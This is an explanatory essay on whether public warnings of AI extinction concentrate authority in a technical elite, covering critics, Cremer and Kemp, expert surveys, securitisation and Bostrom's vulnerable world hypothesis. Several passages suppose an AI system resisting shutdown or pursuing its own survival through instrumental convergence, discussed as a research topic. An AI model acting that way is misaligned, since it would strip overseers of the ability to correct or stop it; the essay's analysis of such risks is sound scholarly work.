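# AI risk warnings, expert authority and the public's role in governance

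## What the dispute is about

Since 2023, company leaders and prominent scientists have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. The best known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, told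 Roose that the statement was short so that people who disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies could all sign it.

The same day, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz's suspicion that AI executives might be asking for regulation to gain a say in the laws, as social media companies had done. Within days, The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* argued more fully that the warning served its signatories. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the magazine that talk of extinction makes the product seem more powerful. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a group opposed to mass surveillance, called the warning "really sophisticated PR". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an article on the website fast.ai, argued that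 if the executives who signed truly thought their present or next systems might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments.

The warnings have since become stronger and more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and GZERO Media reported that Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him.

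*Risk rhetoric* refers to public statements, true or false, meant to persuade people that AI may cause serious harm. Critics fear that it strengthens a *technical elite*, the small group of AI researchers, company leaders, safety specialists and funders whose standing rests on claimed expertise in AI. Its members may become *gatekeepers*, people or bodies that control who may build, use, study or speak with authority about AI. Defenders answer that the warnings inform *public concern*, the worries about AI that people outside the technical elite hold, express and act on. They also argue that such concern is a proper basis for policy in a democracy.

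The technical elite is divided. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led Meta's AI research at the time, did not sign either. Some signatories came from outside the technical elite, including a congressman, a former UN disarmament official and the climate writer Bill McKibben.

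### Being believed and having the power to decide

"Authority" can mean two things in this debate. *Epistemic authority* is being believed about what is true, for example about how likely a danger is. *Decision authority* is the power to decide what happens, for example which models a company may release.

Medicine separates believing an expert from letting the expert decide. A patient believes the doctor about the prognosis but decides on the treatment. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, makes this a professional duty in its guidance *Decision making and consent*. Doctors must explain the prognosis, how uncertain it is and the options, including doing nothing. They should disclose any relevant conflict of interest, and they must not press the patient to accept their advice. The GMC also tells doctors to ask which risks the patient would accept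 for a given outcome. Doctors cannot answer that for the patient from their medical training, which is a large part of why the choice belongs to the patient.

The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better should therefore rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) he objected, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what the law should be. But he argues that their knowledge justifies their rule only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept their claim to know better, and he doubts that any such claim would pass. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test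 comes close to defending democracy by assuming it.

Caplan's reply is most persuasive where everyone wants the same outcome and can tell who knows how to reach it. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, but how much benefit to give up for a given reduction in the risk is a matter of values. It is also unclear who knows best. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Hinton and LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

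The medical comparison has limits. A patient decides about their own body, but releasing a powerful model may affect everybody, so somebody has to decide on behalf of others. Expert advice also influences decisions even when the expert has no formal power. The GMC warns doctors that their own preferences can affect their advice and how they word it. An adviser who chooses which options to present partly determines the outcome, and critics of AI warnings think much the same happens in politics.

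### Truth, motive and gain

Much of the argument runs together three questions. Is the warning true? Why do people make it? Who gains authority from it?

Accusations against people who warn about AI risk usually start with their motives. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* offers the best evidence against the idea that company leaders invented the danger to sell their products. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was debating the risk in 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. Hinton and Bengio now campaign on the issue without a major AI company behind them. This evidence makes it hard to believe that company leaders made the danger up. Sincere people may still repeat a belief more loudly when doing so is useful, though,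 and the evidence leaves open whether the warnings are correct, since people can hold a mistaken belief for decades.

Self-interest does not make a warning false. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that AI's risks can be real and so can the rewards of a stock market listing, so one statement may be both an alarm and an advertisement. Listeners have reason to discount a bare assertion from someone with money at stake, but that reason hardly applies to an argument or an experiment that outsiders can check.

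A sincere warning can still benefit the people who give it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who counts some of the signatories as friends and mentors, wrote in Undark that most of them were genuinely worried. He still thought that the warning raised the status of the people closest to AI and pointed towards easier rules for them. Calo also rated the danger as low, but his point about status would hold even if the danger were high. If AI could kill everyone, people would still have to decide whether companies, a regulator or a legislature should control it, and on what terms.

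If a group gains authority after giving a warning, that alone doesn't show that it gave the warning to gain authority or that the warning was wrong. An honest warning might bring power that the group never sought. Swoboda and colleagues point out that a company that stirred up fear on purpose would be taking a risk, because a frightened public and its representatives would probably regulate it more. A cynical warning might therefore reduce its author's power.

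### Two routes from a warning to a rule

The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe concentrate authority in the technical elite, the *concentration thesis*, is a claim about who gains. It needs every link in this chain:

1. A warning gains attention.
2. That attention decides whom officials consult: they turn to the people who gave the warning or who claim to understand the danger.
3. The people whom they consult shape the rules.
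4. The rules place decision authority with those people, or with companies and offices close to them.

Critics tend to stress one link in the chain or another. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in the scientific journal Nature, complained that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. That complaint concerns the link from attention to consultation, while Kantrowitz's remark about the seat at the table concerns the link from consultation to rules. The chain may end in *regulatory capture*, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A shorter path runs through *securitisation*, in which speakers present an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics.

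The thesis depends on showing that the warnings made a difference at each link, since executives of large companies get meetings with governments anyway. Roose records that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May 2023, before the one-sentence statement appeared, so that statement cannot have led to the meeting. Earlier warnings may have helped, and so may the success of ChatGPT. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives long dominated policy on their own products while playing down the dangers, which suggests that the influence comes from wealth and position. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development.) They consider this explanation more plausible but do not test it against the alternative. It also fits some members of the technical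 elite better than others. A safety specialist at a small non-profit, unlike a chief executive with billions to invest, may well need to have issued a warning to be invited.

Defenders of the warnings expect a different sequence, in which a warning raises public concern, voters and organised groups bring that concern to elected officials, and the officials make rules that address it. The Center for AI Safety appealed to something like this in its press release. It cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, and it presented the statement as affirming a growing public sentiment. The poll came before the statement, so at least some of the concern did not depend on that warning. This sequence can also fail, because people may worry about AI and still rank it far below other issues when they vote, and officials may respond with merely symbolic measures.

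Both chains can operate at once. Public pressure could persuade a legislature to act, and the legislature could then ask the technical elite to draft the law. Evidence that the public cares about AI therefore doesn't refute the concentration thesis, nor does evidence that executives took part in the discussions prove it. Testing the thesis requires establishing who holds decision authority once the rules are in place, and whether that would have been different without the warnings.

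### The camps

**Critics who stress present harms** include Bender, Calo and the editors of *Nature*. They point to discriminatory software, surveillance, lost jobs and the theft of creative work, and say that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. Calo adds that companies might prefer to discuss a hypothetical threat because it costs them far less than repairing damage already done. These critics mostly propose more regulation of existing products. The Atlantic listed public documentation of training data, legal liability for harmful output, antitrust legislation and enforcement of existing civil rights and consumer law. From the left, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) describes the warnings as marketing.

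**Critics who oppose regulation** say something similar about motive. A week after the 2023 statement, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay that, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), described a "moral panic" spread by believers, whom he called "Baptists", and exploited by "Bootleggers". His firm's introduction to *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) says he would prefer the free market to decide AI's future. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng says in NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) that fear wins companies publicity and investment, and helps them persuade regulators to block freely available models that compete with their own.

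Bender and Andreessen can agree that the warnings serve established companies, but she wants those companies under tighter control and he wants the government to leave AI to the market, so their agreement about motive doesn't settle which policy to adopt. Andreessen also has money in technology, and if a financial interest is a reason to suspect people who play up the danger, it is equally a reason to suspect people who play it down.

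**Safety advocates** work both inside and outside the companies. Amodei defends running an AI company despite his worries by arguing that refusing to build AI would mean giving up its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers. He acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Advocates outside the companies often want to take power away from them. Hendrycks, for example, told The Atlantic that the public needs to end the "arms race" between them. Others defend the warnings from outside the industry. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, argues that an influential journal should consider the consequences of being wrong before it tells people to stop discussing a danger.

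Safety advocates and critics who stress present harms are also divided academically, with separate conferences and vocabularies. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites work by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who find that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics deal with each other in four ways: confronting each other openly, ignoring each other, working side by side in separate compartments, and critically attempting to bridge the gap. The divide is not absolute, as Kasirzadeh signed the 2023 statement.

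**Advocates of more public control** care most about who decides. *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (Malik, 2024) describes the "Egbert manoeuvre", which is to insist that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, beyond the reach of democratic pressure. The term comes from a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which King Egbert helps to impose a world government after an atomic war. Malik also thinks the extinction scenarios are wrong, which puts him close to the critics who stress present harms. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also calls for more public control, but its case does not depend on rejecting those scenarios. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says and agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but he objects to letting the AI industry design its own supervision. He argues that outside monitors work in banking because the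 government requires them and can punish banks that resist. Amodei also writes that society must have a say in how AI is used, and he wants governments to require other companies to accept outside evaluators, so Karpf's disagreement with him is over who sets the terms.

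## How warnings decide who counts as an expert

Warnings of AI catastrophe may influence policy before anyone drafts a rule, by suggesting whom officials should consult. Taken together, the critics' accounts describe four steps. First, speakers define the danger as a technical problem, such as how to control a system more capable than its makers. Technical skill then becomes a requirement for joining the discussion. People who know about labour, law or life under automated decisions lose standing because their knowledge seems irrelevant. Finally, funders pay the technical specialists and governments appoint them, which makes the original definition hard to change.

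Suppose a company uses software to set the pace of work in its warehouses. If officials want to know whether the law should allow this, a union negotiator, an employment lawyer and the workers themselves can all tell them things that a machine-learning engineer cannot. If officials want to know whether a future AI system might resist being switched off, the engineer can help, but the negotiator seems to have nothing to add. A government that thinks resistance to shutdown is the urgent problem will mostly invite engineers to advise it.

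Relying on technical specialists is partly justified. Whether a system would resist shutdown depends on how developers build and train it, so judging that takes technical knowledge rather than, for example, knowledge of employment law. Relying on them becomes a problem when they also settle questions of value, such as whether anyone should build the system, how long a delay is worth accepting and who should bear the risk.

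In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) give an example of how a technical definition can narrow the choice of remedies. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord named AI as the largest source of *existential risk* (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) over the next hundred years. Ord acknowledged that slowing or halting AI development could help avoid the danger. According to Cremer and Kemp, he nevertheless recommended research into safe advanced AI over moratoria, transparency measures or surveys of citizens, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, repeated this advice in a report for policymakers. Research programmes give researchers work and influence, while a moratorium depends mainly on governments.

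Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offer some evidence that other kinds of knowledge get left out. For *AI going rogue?* they read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. A considerable share defined dangerous AI by consciousness or similar inner states, which nobody can readily observe. The review supports the charge that academic writers on existential risk neglect social questions, but it can't show whether labour scholars or lawyers lost influence with governments as a result. Bareis and colleagues also deliberately excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which they acknowledge dominate discussion of the subject.

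### O'Sullivan on company leaders as guardians

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe while building AI have made themselves humanity's "reluctant guardians". O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, says they appear to know something terrible that others do not, and to carry a responsibility that others could not be trusted with. People in that position can ask for enormous investment, light regulation and freedom to act as they see fit.

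The role also gives companies a reason to hurry. If a catastrophe is possible and a less careful rival might build the technology first, the careful company ought to stay ahead. Each company can point to the others and to China as such rivals. O'Sullivan thinks this reasoning rules out both a pause and democratic deliberation, because either would let somebody worse take the lead.

O'Sullivan pays particular attention to vocabulary, including the word "alignment", which researchers use for the task of making AI systems do what people want. He objects that treating alignment as the central problem assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical, when it might be political. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, view violent and abusive material so that AI systems can learn to filter it, and many suffer psychological harm. Their work makes AI products safer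 in the ordinary sense, but people discussing AI safety rarely mention them. O'Sullivan would like to give more weight to unions that negotiate over workplace algorithms, and to Indigenous organisations that have developed their own rules for collective control of data.

O'Sullivan's account of money and appointments centres on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through rational calculation. Its donors paid for AI safety research, and organisations close to it advise governments. The movement encourages its supporters to take jobs in public bodies and leading AI companies. He notes that the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, included members with documented links to the movement. Universities in need of money set up AI safety centres, and young researchers follow the grants and the prestige.

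These links show that people with a shared outlook reached positions of influence. Showing that the outlook got them there would require knowing who else was available and what those other people knew. O'Sullivan also concedes that an earlier circle of rationalists around Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose ideas the movement helped spread, clarified questions of control and long-term risk that later informed more practical policy work. A government might therefore have hired people from the movement because they knew the problem it wanted to understand.

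One of O'Sullivan's examples fits his theory badly. In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and Altman returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that Microsoft's leverage decided the outcome, and that companies stop talking about catastrophe when it conflicts with their financial interests. If so, Altman kept his hold on OpenAI through money and staff loyalty, and his reputation as humanity's guardian had little to do with it. That reputation may matter more to legislators than it did in this dispute, but O'Sullivan's essay doesn't test this directly.

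### Cremer and Kemp on an unrepresentative field

When they wrote *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both centres belonged to the field that the paper criticises. Cremer and Kemp aim at what they call the *techno-utopian approach*, the set of ideas on which the study of existential risk began. They break it down into three beliefs:

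- **Transhumanism** holds that there is value in exploring forms of life beyond present humanity, such as biologically enhanced people or minds running on computers.
- **Total utilitarianism** holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being in total, so that adding happy people to the world makes it better.
- **Strong longtermism** holds that, in some situations at least, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

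Together these beliefs give the future enormous weight. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10 million billion people could still come to exist if humanity stays on Earth. On that figure, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than all the people alive today. This is a strong reason to put extinction ahead of almost every other problem, but only for those who accept that possible people count in the same way as living ones.

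The beliefs also affect what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers founded the field, defined existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that technology could give. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technical progress, just as it would if a nuclear war killed everyone soon. Later writers use more neutral phrases, such as the loss of humanity's "potential", but Cremer and Kemp think these phrases only hide the same values. They describe the approach as an ideal type, so an individual researcher may hold some of the beliefs and reject others.

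Cremer and Kemp argue that most people do not share this outlook, and that it is risky to let those who do decide which dangers matter and what to sacrifice to avoid them. The evidence on public values is indirect, since it comes from two surveys that did not sample the general public. In one, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In the other, a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp call the combined view "likely" rare and ask for much more research into what people want from the far future.

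Cremer and Kemp have firmer evidence about money, at least up to 2021. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Musk. The technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked. The largest funder they list is Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation founded by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It had given more than $14 million to the Oxford institute where Cremer worked and $55 million to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. By 1 December 2021 its grants on potential risks from AI came to $196 million, some of it for risks much less severe than existential ones. These figures show who funded the field as it was being built, but they predate the release of ChatGPT, and the funders may have changed since.

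Cremer and Kemp argue that the field was deliberately seeking influence and getting it, which is their reply to scholars who might say they only study and advise while somebody else decides. Existential risk had appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General, Boris Johnson had referred to Ord while prime minister, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was passing the field's advice to the British government. Researchers were using their epistemic authority to gain some influence over decision authority. In the book-chapter version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to existential risk. They also worry that talk of extinction could be used to excuse exceptional measures.

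Based on this diagnosis, they propose separating the study of how a catastrophe might happen from the ethics of extinction and the question of which futures are good. Researchers would state their moral and factual assumptions openly and borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, which examine how exposed and vulnerable a society is as well as the hazards it faces. The field would recruit people with different values, backgrounds and disciplines. Its policy recommendations would go to deliberative assemblies and need the approval of ordinary citizens, because those citizens would bear the risk.

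### The replies

Cremer and Kemp grant that researchers can be unrepresentative and still be right, because how common a view is has no bearing on whether it is true. Seismologists are not a random sample of the population either, and few people would want a different sort of person to estimate the risk of an earthquake. But seismologists can check their methods against thousands of past earthquakes. Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction in that way, so a mistaken assumption that everybody in the field shares may survive for a long time.

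A neglected problem needs specialists before the public takes an interest, and the first people to work on it are usually atypical in some way. If donors had waited for a representative group to study extinction, the field that Cremer and Kemp want to reform might not exist. They accept that the techno-utopian approach helped to establish it. The need for early specialists is a good defence of how the field started but a weaker defence of leaving it as it is, because a field with hundreds of millions of dollars can afford to hire people who disagree with its founders.

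The objection about values is also weaker against warnings of extinction than against the wider idea of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp accept that people with very different moral views want to avoid extinction. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* mentioned extinction but not technological maturity or trillions of future people, so a person could sign it without holding any of the three beliefs. Values still matter when people decide how much to give up for safety.

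Cremer (2021) described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, which drew some of the sharpest replies. One commenter thought the paper made too many assertions with too little argument, and that it ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. Unborn people cannot take part in an assembly, and its living members may favour their own interests.

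The post is also evidence that funding might influence a field without any funder giving an order. Cremer reported that senior scholars had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared that criticism of leading figures would lose them grants. Other researchers thanked the pair in private but did not want their names linked to the argument. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified. Several funders replied that it was not, including one who wrote that whoever had predicted their displeasure "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and another who offered to fund critical work. Nobody in the exchange cited a case of retaliation. Still, researchers who expect to be punished may keep quiet even if the funder would have welcomed the criticism, and they have few other sources of funding when a few donors supply most of the money.

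### Every camp has its own experts

Warnings of extinction give some people standing and take it from others, and so do other statements about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three camps on four dimensions, using the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's idea of a *sociotechnical imaginary*. This is a shared vision of a desirable future and of the science and technology that would bring it about, which institutions adopt and people act out in public. The paper uses one text for each camp. *The Problem* (2025), by the long-established Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents those who warn of extinction. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents those who want to speed AI up. A 2022 statement of research philosophy by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics who stress present harms.

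| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vision of the future** | Probable extinction unless governments halt or strictly control development | Abundance through ever faster growth | Repair of past injustice, with technology serving marginalised communities |
| **Social order and values** | Survival comes first, and AI companies do not take the danger seriously enough | Entrepreneurs and engineers drive progress, while regulators obstruct it | Communities help to choose and design research, and receive payment for it |
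| **Role of science and technology** | Capable of great progress, but AI could take science out of human hands | A remedy for every material problem | Always political, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
| **Room for human choice** | A narrow chance for coordinated international action | Free markets, provided that governments stay out of the way | Collective action from below |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each of the three texts treats the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. They also find that MIRI would put international authorities in charge, Andreessen would choose entrepreneurs and DAIR would choose marginalised communities. DAIR defines experts most broadly, since it counts people's experience of a technology as knowledge that researchers should pay for.

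The MIRI text fits O'Sullivan's theory poorly. It warns of extinction in the strongest terms but describes the companies as unfit to deal with it, so it gives their leaders no claim to be guardians. It also shows that Cremer and Kemp's complaint that researchers won't consider stopping a dangerous technology no longer applies to the whole field. Oldenburg and Papyshev still classify MIRI's remedy as technocratic, because it relies on central global coordination. A treaty of that kind would shift power from companies to governments, and perhaps to the specialists who advise them.

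The study examines one text per camp, so it can establish what each text proposes but not how many people in the camp agree with it, let alone whether it changed any policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe similar assumptions in laws and strategies from Europe, the Americas, Russia and China, but they say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. They name lobbying and press coverage as two possible routes and leave both to future interviews. A law may also resemble a manifesto because both responded to the same events.

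### Who the experts are

Much of this argument rests on assumptions about who the experts are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) records the make-up of a panel of 272 experts who took part in an online *Delphi study* between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing one another's anonymous responses.

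Of the 211 members with a recorded region, 79% came from North America or Europe, three people from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Men made up 68% of the panel and women 26%. The figures on employers give the critics less support. Among the 227 members with a recorded employer, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Only nine people, or 4%, worked for a *frontier developer*, one of the companies that train the most capable models. Academics may still depend on grants from the donors Cremer and Kemp list, and the study has no data on who funded its members' work.

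The panel required credentials that were more professional than technical. Members needed either two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a think tank, a government AI agency or a university, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Policy specialists could qualify easily, but a shop steward who had spent ten years bargaining over scheduling software probably could not, unless she had also published on the subject. About 46% of members claimed expertise in AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, compared with 24% for inequality and the quality of employment.

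Even so, the panel's concerns extended beyond losing control of AI. When members chose their three greatest concerns over the next five years, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included the centralisation of power, which came second out of 24 risks. Those who claimed expertise in centralised power estimated, on average, an 18% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies added no further safeguards. Harm counted as catastrophic if it reached thresholds such as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues caution that the members were specialists in AI risk with no proven record in forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a panel may be unusually worried.

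The panel gave most of the responsibility for addressing these risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI, and little to the people most exposed to harm. Members were judging who has the duty and the means to prevent harm, and one of them argued that giving responsibility to affected people would excuse the powerful. Making companies responsible does not hand them control, as a critic might claim, because a duty to prevent accidents does not include the right to decide how many are acceptable.

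How serious the danger appears can also depend on which experts are consulted. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists, mostly academic researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. A minister who consulted only the safety researchers would hear that the danger is real and perhaps underrated, although people in industry think, on balance, that it is overstated.

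Field describes two outlooks behind these answers. Some specialists see AI as a tool that people can control, and others see it as an agent that may escape control. Those who held the tool view tended to know less of the safety literature. Only 21% of all respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as their own survival. Of those familiar with research on supervising systems more capable than humans, 15% believed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

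Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, which would be a reason to listen more to safety specialists. But the causation could equally run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, and short readings on AI risk barely changed anyone's opinion. About one in ten of the people invited took part, including around ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Few respondents dismissed the danger outright. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought that others exaggerate them.

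A smaller European study, *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), questioned 29 policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry representatives over two rounds in mid-2024. In the first round, 55% of the 22 participants (about twelve people) named the concentration of power as a particular worry for democratic societies, 46% named disinformation and 41% named algorithmic discrimination. Several participants said that near-term and medium-term harm to society concerned them more than extinction. Only two of the 22 came from industry, and the organisers had invited people with a record in digital policy, so a panel of machine-learning engineers might well have answered differently. The participants also considered greater citizen participation in AI governance desirable, but they thought it less likely to happen and harder to put into practice.

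## How talk of emergency can justify exceptional powers

A warning can shift power slowly by changing which experts a government listens to. Securitisation is faster, because people who believe their survival is at stake may accept secrecy, surveillance or rule by decree. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed the idea in the 1990s. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains.

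### The steps of securitisation

Governments handle most political issues through public debate and ordinary law. A securitised issue escapes those limits. It gets there in five steps:

1. A speaker, usually someone with power or standing, declares that there is a threat.
2. The speaker names something under threat that has a claim to survive, such as a state, a nation or an ecosystem.
3. The speaker says that the threat is existential and so urgent that normal procedures cannot deal with it.
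4. An audience, which may be the public or other members of the political or military elite, accepts or rejects the claim.
5. If the audience accepts it, the government can take exceptional measures, such as suspending civil rights.

Buzan and his co-authors call the first three steps a "securitising move". The move fails if the audience doesn't believe in the threat or won't accept the measure.

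The theory describes how people come to treat something as a threat to survival, however large the danger actually is. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Governments have used terrorism, not road accidents, to justify mass surveillance and war. A real threat can go through the same five steps. Some critics of the Copenhagen scholars want climate change securitised so that governments will mobilise enough resources against it.

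The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* was at most a partial securitising move. Executives and scientists warned of a threat to humanity, but they set no deadline and asked for "a global priority", not for any particular power. A government could respond by passing an ordinary law after ordinary debate, which would make AI a political issue but not a securitised one. Critics who say that AI warnings securitise the subject therefore need to identify an audience that accepted both the threat and a measure outside the normal rules.

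### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most developed argument that extreme stakes could outweigh the usual limits on state power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

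Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. Any capable science student could then have destroyed a city, and among millions of people a few would have done it. Banning physics research would only have delayed the discovery, and nobody could have removed all the glass and metal.

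Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

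Bostrom finds only two general remedies: policing good enough to stop almost any individual before they act, and global governance strong enough to control states. He illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI software scans the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom also mentions AI itself as a possible black ball of a different kind, one that gives states strong incentives to use it destructively. In that case, global governance would matter more than surveillance of individuals.

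Bostrom also argues against waiting until the danger is obvious. A surveillance system would take years to build, while there might be only days of warning, so a government might have to build the system early and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch the system on.

Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the case for such powers outweighs the case against. He argues that the possibility of a black ball adds a reason in favour, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. But he tells readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general protection.

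Even a small chance of extinction can outweigh a large loss of privacy. But Bostrom also says that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might never resume. That permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Whether an exceptional power is worth having therefore depends on how much it lowers the risk of extinction and how much it raises the risk of permanent tyranny, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

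### Kemp on the abuse of emergency powers

Kemp (2021), who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, argues in *The 'Stomp Reflex'*, an essay for BBC Future, that leaders react to a crisis by strengthening the top of the hierarchy and restricting everyone else. Kemp counts 124 countries that declared a state of emergency over Covid-19 in 2020. Thirty-two used the military or its powers to enforce the rules, and 22 used surveillance drones.

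States of emergency also tend to outlast their causes. The United States had 32 national emergencies in force in February 2020, the oldest 39 years old, and presidents of both parties had kept renewing them. Adolf Hitler invoked the emergency article of the German constitution in 1933, and the resulting state of emergency lasted all twelve years of the Third Reich. By contrast, the Roman Republic appointed dictators 95 times over 300 years, and they rarely abused the office, which lasted six months at most and left control of the budget with the Senate.

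Kemp is just as worried about powers that legislatures grant by ordinary votes in frightening times, such as the surveillance powers in the USA Patriot Act of 2001. Such powers complicate the test for securitisation, because a legislature can follow its normal procedures and still pass a law it would have rejected a year earlier.

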